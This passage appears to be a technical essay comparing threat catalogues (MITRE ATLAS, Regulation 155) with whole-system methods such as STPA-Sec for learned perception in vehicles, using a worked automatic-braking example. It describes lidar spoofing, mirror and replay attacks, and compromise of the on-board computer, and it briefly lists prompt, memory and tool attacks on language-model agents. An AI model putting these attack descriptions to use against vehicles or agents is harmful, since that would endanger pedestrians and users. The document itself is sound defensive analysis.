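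Some of these labels are matters of judgement. A mirror interferes with a lidar in the everyday sense, but the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, so a manufacturer could argue that a roadside mirror is not a cyber threat.

Each attack in the table gets some coverage in at least one of the three catalogues, so the strong version of the claim, that these attacks appear in neither kind of catalogue, is wrong. But none of the three names lidar spoofing as an attack, although researchers have studied it since 2015 and demonstrated it on moving vehicles.

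### A missing attack and a missing effect

A threat catalogue can fail an analyst by omitting an attack or by listing it without describing its effect on the learned component.

An attack missing from one catalogue often appears in another. ATLAS omits GNSS spoofing, but Annex 5 of Regulation 155 requires carmakers to consider it. The regulation applies only to road vehicles, so a company that builds delivery drones could use ATLAS and the NIST index as its checklists and never see GNSS spoofing mentioned.

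A missing effect is harder to notice because the checklist appears complete. MITRE's account of the Ray campaign accurately records what the intruders are known to have done, but an analyst who used it to estimate the harm from a similar break-in would probably list stolen computing power and leaked passwords and miss other harm an intruder could do. For a hospital that runs a diagnostic model on the cluster, wrong diagnoses could be much worse.

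The same problem can distort a severity score. For example, Red Hat gave no weight to data integrity when it rated the missing login in Feast.

Annex 5 partly covers the effect of an attack. It directs manufacturers to consider possible impacts, including on the safe operation of the vehicle, and the regulation requires them to assess how the vehicle's parts interact. An analyst who starts from interference with sensors should therefore also ask what the vehicle would do. The annex does not help answer that question, and the answer can be surprising. For example, when a lidar loses the points that represent a pedestrian, the car may receive no error message and keep driving.

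ATLAS's entry on the physical environment has the opposite weakness. It states the effect, that the attacker influences the model, but not the attack. A carmaker that looked up a lidar removal attack in both catalogues would find "interference with sensors" in one and influence on a model in the other. It would also find two mitigations, controls on remote access and a second type of sensor, but only the second could help. The carmaker would still have to work out that a strong pulse can hide a real object from the lidar, and that the car would then ignore the object if its fusion rule requires both sensors to agree.

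### The case for narrow catalogues

The maintainers of these catalogues have good reasons to limit their scope. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, write that traditional cybersecurity models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. On this view, ATLAS should concentrate on what is new and refer readers to ATT&CK for the rest. Copying ATT&CK's hundreds of entries would make ATLAS much longer and leave MITRE with two versions of each to maintain.

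Links avoid most of this duplication. In ATLAS, 14 of the 16 tactics and 28 of the 101 techniques link to ATT&CK. An analyst who follows the link for a break-in gets a general description of how such intrusions work, which is probably all the analyst needs to secure the server.

However, the links have two weaknesses. All 28 technique links lead to the version of ATT&CK for company networks, and none to the industrial version, which covers falsified sensor readings. Links can also fall out of date. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into two (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026), but the July version of ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic with a link to the old one.

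Narrow scope is a good reason to leave out GNSS spoofing of a Kalman filter, which involves no learned component. It is a weaker reason to say so little about lidar spoofing, which researchers have used many times to make learned detectors report false objects or miss real ones. Lack of evidence cannot explain the thin coverage, because lidar spoofing worked in research years ago. That is enough for "Feasible", the lowest of the evidence labels that ATLAS has given its techniques since September 2025.

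The makeup of the group that helps develop ATLAS may partly explain this. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies for contributing to the latest phase of work, including five banks, several security firms and Microsoft, but no carmaker or drone manufacturer. That phase produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and Cunningham and Dotter single out the expanded coverage of AI agents and language models. Most of the contributors probably use these systems, and real attacks on them are more common than lidar spoofing, so the priorities are sensible for a bank, though less so for a company that operates robotaxis.

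MITRE does not present its list of techniques as covering everything that can go wrong. In a mitigation called AI Red Team, added on July 21, 2026, it advises organisations to test the whole system, including data flows, infrastructure and non-AI components, to draw the system's parts, and to consider physical routes of attack. This resembles the methods that start from the system instead of a list.

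### Where the claim is out of date

ATLAS now covers attacks on language models and agents through poisoned documents, altered memories, changed system prompts and malicious tools, none of which require changing the model's weights. The claim that AI catalogues consider only the model is therefore wrong about these systems, though it was more accurate in 2021, when ATLAS had 30 techniques. The claim has also been out of date for attacks on servers since at least December 2024, when ATT&CK added the Ray campaign.

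This remains largely true of how the AI catalogues treat physical sensors. ATLAS has added a few words on laser pointers and light bulbs since 2021, but it still has no technique for spoofing any specific kind of sensor. MITRE could close much of this gap by adding sub-techniques for lidar, cameras and motion sensors under Physical Environment Access, each linked to the industrial version of ATT&CK. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so anyone who says the catalogue lacks an attack should give the version they checked.

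## 2013 to 2026: finding these hazards by analysing the whole system

Engineers can also start from the harm they want to prevent, rather than from a catalogue of threats, and ask what false information could make the system cause it. A car will not brake if its data wrongly show an empty road, whether the error came from a laser, a network cable or an intruder on the car's computer. Engineers can therefore identify the danger before they know every attack that could cause it.

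### STPA-Sec

Young and Leveson (2013) proposed a method of this kind, STPA-Sec, in *Systems thinking for safety and security*. It extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use to find hazards in complex systems. Many older safety methods focus on component failures. STPA also covers accidents in which no component fails but the components interact in unintended ways, as Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*. The roadside mirror is an example, because the lidar and the brakes both work as designed.

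The analysis begins with *losses*, outcomes that the people responsible for the system consider unacceptable, such as a pedestrian's death. Analysts then identify the hazards that could lead to those losses and draw the system as a set of *control loops*. In each loop, a controller (software or a person) sends commands and receives feedback, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the feedback is wrong, a controller that works correctly can still give a dangerous command.

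For each command, the analysts ask whether it could cause a hazard if the controller gave it, failed to give it, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. Each dangerous case is called an *unsafe control action*. The last step is to find what could cause each one. Feedback may be false, missing or late. The controller may also misinterpret correct feedback, or a correct command may never reach the brakes. STPA-Sec differs from STPA mainly at this step, where analysts also consider people who would deliberately create these conditions.

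An analyst using STPA in 2013 could have written "the lidar reports nothing where a pedestrian is standing" ten years before researchers demonstrated a laser attack that causes this. Researchers have since applied STPA to many systems with learned components, most often road vehicles, according to the survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023).

### How the vehicle standards divide the problem

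Carmakers usually follow standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which call for separate analyses of safety and security. For safety, ISO 26262 describes a *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA). Analysts rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could regain control, and then set safety goals. For security, ISO/SAE 21434 describes a *threat analysis and risk assessment* (TARA), in which analysts rate each attack by its impact and feasibility.

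In *SAHARA* (2015), Macher, Sporer and colleagues combined safety and security analysis before ISO/SAE 21434 existed. SAHARA starts with an ordinary hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Analysts then look for attacks using STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining more access than allowed). They score the resources and know-how each attack needs and how critical its effects would be. According to *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017), threats that score above 2 for criticality go to the safety analysis.

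Two later ISO documents deal with failures that occur without a fault or an attack. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a detector that misses pedestrians in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI.

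| Method or standard | Deliberate false sensing | Learned components |
|---|---|---|
| SAHARA | Covered if the analyst applies "spoofing" or "tampering" to a sensor | No separate step |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Covered by the general threat analysis, without specific sensor attacks | Little specific guidance |
| ISO 21448 | Outside its scope, which excludes cybersecurity threats | Included if their limitations cause a hazard |
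| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not among the risks listed in its scope | Its main subject |

Under this division, the same hazard can go to different teams. If a badly parked glass van reflects the lidar's beams and creates a phantom object, ISO 21448 applies because it covers the effects of a vehicle's surroundings. If someone deliberately places a mirror in the same spot, the lidar detects the same phantom, but ISO assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. The security team may know little about how a detector responds to a phantom, and the safety team may consider the mirror someone else's responsibility.

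ISO/SAE 21434 does not resolve this by itself. According to an analysis cited in *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), the standard sets out a process and minimum criteria but stays abstract. A TARA can still start from harm. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) works through an example that starts with a damaging event, an attacker lowering the car's speed, and finds four attack paths to it. Whether such an analysis includes a laser attack depends on whether the analysts treat the sensor's measurement as something to protect.

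ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the other standards and concentrates on the shortcomings of AI components, although an annex includes an STPA example. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements from several sources, including a definition of the inputs the AI system will receive. A carmaker could include jammed lidar scans in that definition and require the system to recognise them. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

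*Safety goals in vehicle security analyses* proposes a simple way to connect the analyses, which is to add the safety goals from the HARA to the security goals in the TARA. The security team would then have to consider how an attacker could violate a goal such as "brake for pedestrians", for example through false sensing.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, combined a HARA and a TARA for learned perception. They included the integrity of sensor data and gave a high risk rating to objects that an attacker designs to disturb it. But they started from five weaknesses of neural networks, such as poor robustness, and set aside assets that those weaknesses do not directly affect, including the environment in which the network runs. Their analysis would therefore miss an intruder who replaces a correct detection.

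### Automatic braking, step by step

Consider an invented car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. A lidar and a camera send data to an on-board computer, which runs a learned detector. Tracking software follows the detected objects, and a controller decides when to brake. The loss is a pedestrian's death, and the hazard is that the car is moving towards a pedestrian without enough room to stop. The brake command can be unsafe in four ways:

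| Problem with the command | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Missing | The controller does not brake for a pedestrian |
| Unnecessary | It brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind |
| Badly timed | It brakes when the car can no longer stop in time |
| Too short | It releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still ahead |

The rest of the example concerns the missing command. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres per second, can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and must stop for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. The time it has to decide is:

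time available = (distance − speed² / (2 × deceleration)) / speed

Braking takes about 16 metres, so the car has 14 metres, or one second, in which to detect the pedestrian and begin to brake. To do that, the controller needs several kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Source | Error that could prevent braking |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pedestrian is ahead, and how far away | Lidar, camera and detector | The pedestrian is missing or appears too far away |
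| How fast the gap is closing | Tracking software | The pedestrian appears to move away |
| The car's own speed | Wheel sensors | The reading is too low |
| The age of the data | Time stamps | Old data appear new |
| Whether each sensor can see | Sensor's health report | A blinded sensor appears healthy |
| Whether the brakes have responded | Measured deceleration | The car appears to be slowing when it is not |

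Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues, in *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, made a broader list of the data an automated vehicle depends on. They rated sensor data as needing integrity but not availability. The braking example shows that it needs both, since missing lidar points can be as dangerous as false ones. They rated satellite time as needing both. If the car sets its clock from GNSS, a spoofer might make old data look new, so the controller should check the age of data against a clock that GNSS cannot reset.

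An attacker could cause the missing command in a different way at each part of the system. At the sensor, an attacker could use a laser to replace the pedestrian's lidar points with random ones. The detector would report nobody, and a simple controller would treat the road as clear. The analysts would therefore require that, if the lidar returns no usable points from part of the car's path for half a second, the controller treat that part as unknown and begin to slow down. Waiting half a second uses half of the available time. This requirement would not catch a mirror that hides an object, because the reflected points look usable, so the analysts would need another requirement for mirrors.

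Someone with access to the car's internal network could replay recordings of an empty road over the link between the sensors and the computer. As in the Stuxnet attack, the recordings would agree with one another. The requirement is that *the computer must reject any scan or picture that lacks the sensor's signature, repeats an earlier sequence number or is more than a tenth of a second old.* Rejecting the recordings leaves the controller without data, so a rejection must also trigger the slowing response. Malicious firmware inside the lidar could still sign false scans.

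An intruder could also take over the on-board computer, which runs the detector just as a server runs a chatbot. The detector correctly reports the pedestrian, but the intruder sends the controller an empty list. Checking the list's age would not help, because the intruder can send a new one every time. The controller needs a second source that the intruder does not control. *A separate computer, with its own connection to a distance sensor, must be able to apply the brakes without the detector's agreement.* This computer could use a fixed rule instead of a learned model, though it might then brake for harmless objects more often.

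None of these requirements involves retraining the detector.

Shimizu and colleagues did a fuller analysis of automatic braking that uses radar, cameras and lidar. They identified 21 unsafe control actions, 14 of them related to automatic braking, and 15 hazard scenarios. They matched the hazard scenarios with 11 types of sensor attack from published research to produce 102 attack scenarios. They used STPA to find where false information would be dangerous, but they needed the list of attacks to work out how someone could produce it.

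### Short and flickering errors

The half-second limit in the braking example may be too generous, because a controller can fail after a shorter error. In December 2025, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl tested this in a driving simulator (*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*). They altered the output of a learned lidar detector to reproduce errors that attacks can cause, without simulating lasers or mirrors, and recorded how automatic braking and adaptive cruise control responded.

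The team first ran each of six driving scenarios 120 times without an attack. The braking controller applied emergency braking when the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, fell below 1.2 seconds. The cars had no collisions in normal highway driving. The team then repeated the scenarios with errors in the detections.

| Error | Result |
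|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead disappears for more than 0.4 seconds | Collisions in 27.3% of highway runs |
| A phantom appears | Emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs |
| Distances appear 20% too long | Braking starts an average of 0.5 seconds late on the highway |
| Detections flicker between scans | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

The disappearances were dangerous even though the vehicle came back into view before the crash, because the controller treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment. This delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 17 metres. Most of the phantoms that caused emergency braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

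This is good evidence that brief errors can matter and that a controller's memory affects the outcome. The exact rates are less reliable, because Ganiuly and colleagues do not give the number of attacked runs behind each percentage and some of their figures for normal driving contradict each other. For example, they report emergency braking in 6.1% of normal runs, but the time to collision in those runs never fell below 1.6 seconds and the threshold was 1.2 seconds. The study also used simple controllers without a camera to confirm the detections, so a commercial car might respond differently.

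The team then added safeguards to the controller without changing the detector. Requiring an object to appear in three consecutive scans before emergency braking reduced false braking by 63.7%. But an attacker could keep restarting the count by erasing a pedestrian from every third scan, and the controller might never apply emergency braking. The study did not test this attack.

Shimizu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simulator, with a car approaching a pedestrian while an attacker jammed its radar. The car crashed less often when its tracking software accepted an object after two detections in two readings than when the software required nine in twelve, but it also sometimes braked too soon. If the sensor takes ten readings a second, waiting for nine detections instead of two adds at least 0.7 seconds. A requirement to ignore brief phantom objects therefore also needs a limit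 on how late the car may brake for a real person.

### Comparisons with checklists

There is only weak evidence that whole-system analysis finds more attacks than a checklist. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) compares three methods stage by stage on one ship system. An analyst using STRIDE looks for six kinds of threat, one using CORAS draws diagrams of threats and risks, and one using STPA-Sec identifies when each control action, or its absence, creates a hazard. The comparison shows that the methods lead analysts to consider different questions, but not which method would find more real attacks.

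*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) reports a trial of two other methods, not STPA-Sec. One team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards a smaller set of threats. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. Reviewers accepted 12 of the STRIDE threats and all 13 of the eSTRIDE threats as correct. Many of the other STRIDE entries lacked enough information to judge. Eight of the correct eSTRIDE threats were high priority, compared with four for STRIDE. Only one team used each method, so the difference could be due to the people as much as the method.

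Shimizu and colleagues also cite a comparison in which STPA identified more scenarios than fault tree analysis, an older method that works backwards from an accident to combinations of failures. That supports using STPA for safety, but the comparison didn't test it against an attack catalogue. A useful trial would give several teams the same car or medical device, assign some a catalogue and others STPA-Sec, and count how many previously demonstrated attacks each team found per hour.

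### Labour, diagrams and likelihoods

Whole-system analysis takes a lot of work. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, automated part of STPA-Sec for medical devices that use machine learning. Their tool reads device documents, searches a public database for known software flaws and uses a language model to suggest how an attacker could exploit each flaw to falsify the device's data. In one case, the tool described how an intruder could exploit an image viewer on a clinic's network to alter eye scans before a learned model grades them.

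The tool took about three minutes on that device, compared with the team's estimate of 5.5 hours for an analyst. Across five devices, people confirmed 36 of the 57 flaws that the tool selected as relevant, a precision of 63.2%. Two other language models rated the attack descriptions 95.3% accurate when the five devices were weighted equally, but only about 89% accurate across all 36 descriptions. Hallajiyan and colleagues still recommend a final human review.

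The tool saves labour by searching a database of known software flaws, so it would not suggest a roadside mirror or a new way to fool a sensor. Engineers still have to identify losses and hazards and draw the system, which is the part of the analysis that might reveal an unknown attack.

The method also depends on the analyst's diagram. If the diagram omits a connection, nobody will ask what happens when someone changes the data on it. Shimizu and colleagues combined the sensors and the braking computer in one box to keep their diagram simple, which hides the link between them. Analysts can reduce this risk by having the people who build and maintain the system check the diagram. Each scenario traces back to a specific loss, which makes gaps easier for reviewers to notice, though no review can prove that the analysis is complete.

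STPA-Sec also does not estimate how likely an attack is, so it gives little help in choosing between a hundred scenarios. Its defenders can reply that such estimates are unreliable, because attackers choose their targets and methods change. A defence that keeps the system out of a dangerous state also works against attacks nobody predicted. These are good reasons not to discard a scenario just because it seems unlikely, but a company with a limited budget still has to decide which scenarios to address first. It could use STPA-Sec to find the scenarios and a TARA to rate their feasibility. It would then usually address an attack with a roadside mirror before one with malicious lidar firmware.

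### Choosing a safe fallback

Under the requirements in the braking example, the car must slow down when it cannot trust its data. This *fallback behaviour* matters most in cars without a human driver. Pavlitska and colleagues note that a Level 4 car, which drives itself without relying on a person to take over, cannot hand control to a driver when perception fails.

In the simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, slowing down when detections became unstable cut highway collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% in runs where the vehicle ahead disappeared. Average travel time rose by 6.8%. Sudden slowdowns can also be dangerous. After false emergency braking, the gap to another vehicle fell below 1.2 seconds in 38.7% of affected runs, which made a rear-end collision more likely.

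An attacker may also want the vehicle to stop. A robber could jam a delivery vehicle's lidar to make it stop in a deserted street, and an enemy could do the same to a military vehicle in an ambush. A vehicle that always stops when its sensors disagree is easier to exploit in this way than one that sometimes continues. Analysts who list only collisions as losses would count the stopped vehicle as safe, so they should also list being trapped in a dangerous place as a loss.

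The car can often slow down without stopping completely. Its speed is safe if it can react and brake within the distance that its remaining sensors can confirm is clear:

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration) ≤ confirmed distance

If the car can confirm that the next 10 metres are clear, it can travel at about 30 kilometres an hour, assuming a reaction time of half a second and the same braking as before. It could then leave the jammed area or reach a place where stopping is less dangerous. If it cannot confirm any clear distance, it has to stop, even if that helps the attacker.

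The right response to suspicious data also depends on the system. A car can usually stop, but an insulin pump that rejects a suspicious glucose reading cannot withhold insulin indefinitely, because that could also harm the patient. It might continue with a conservative dose for a short time while it requests a second measurement. A robotaxi company should also consider that one false message or corrupted update could make every car stop at once. Even if each stop is safe individually, together they could block roads and ambulances across a city.
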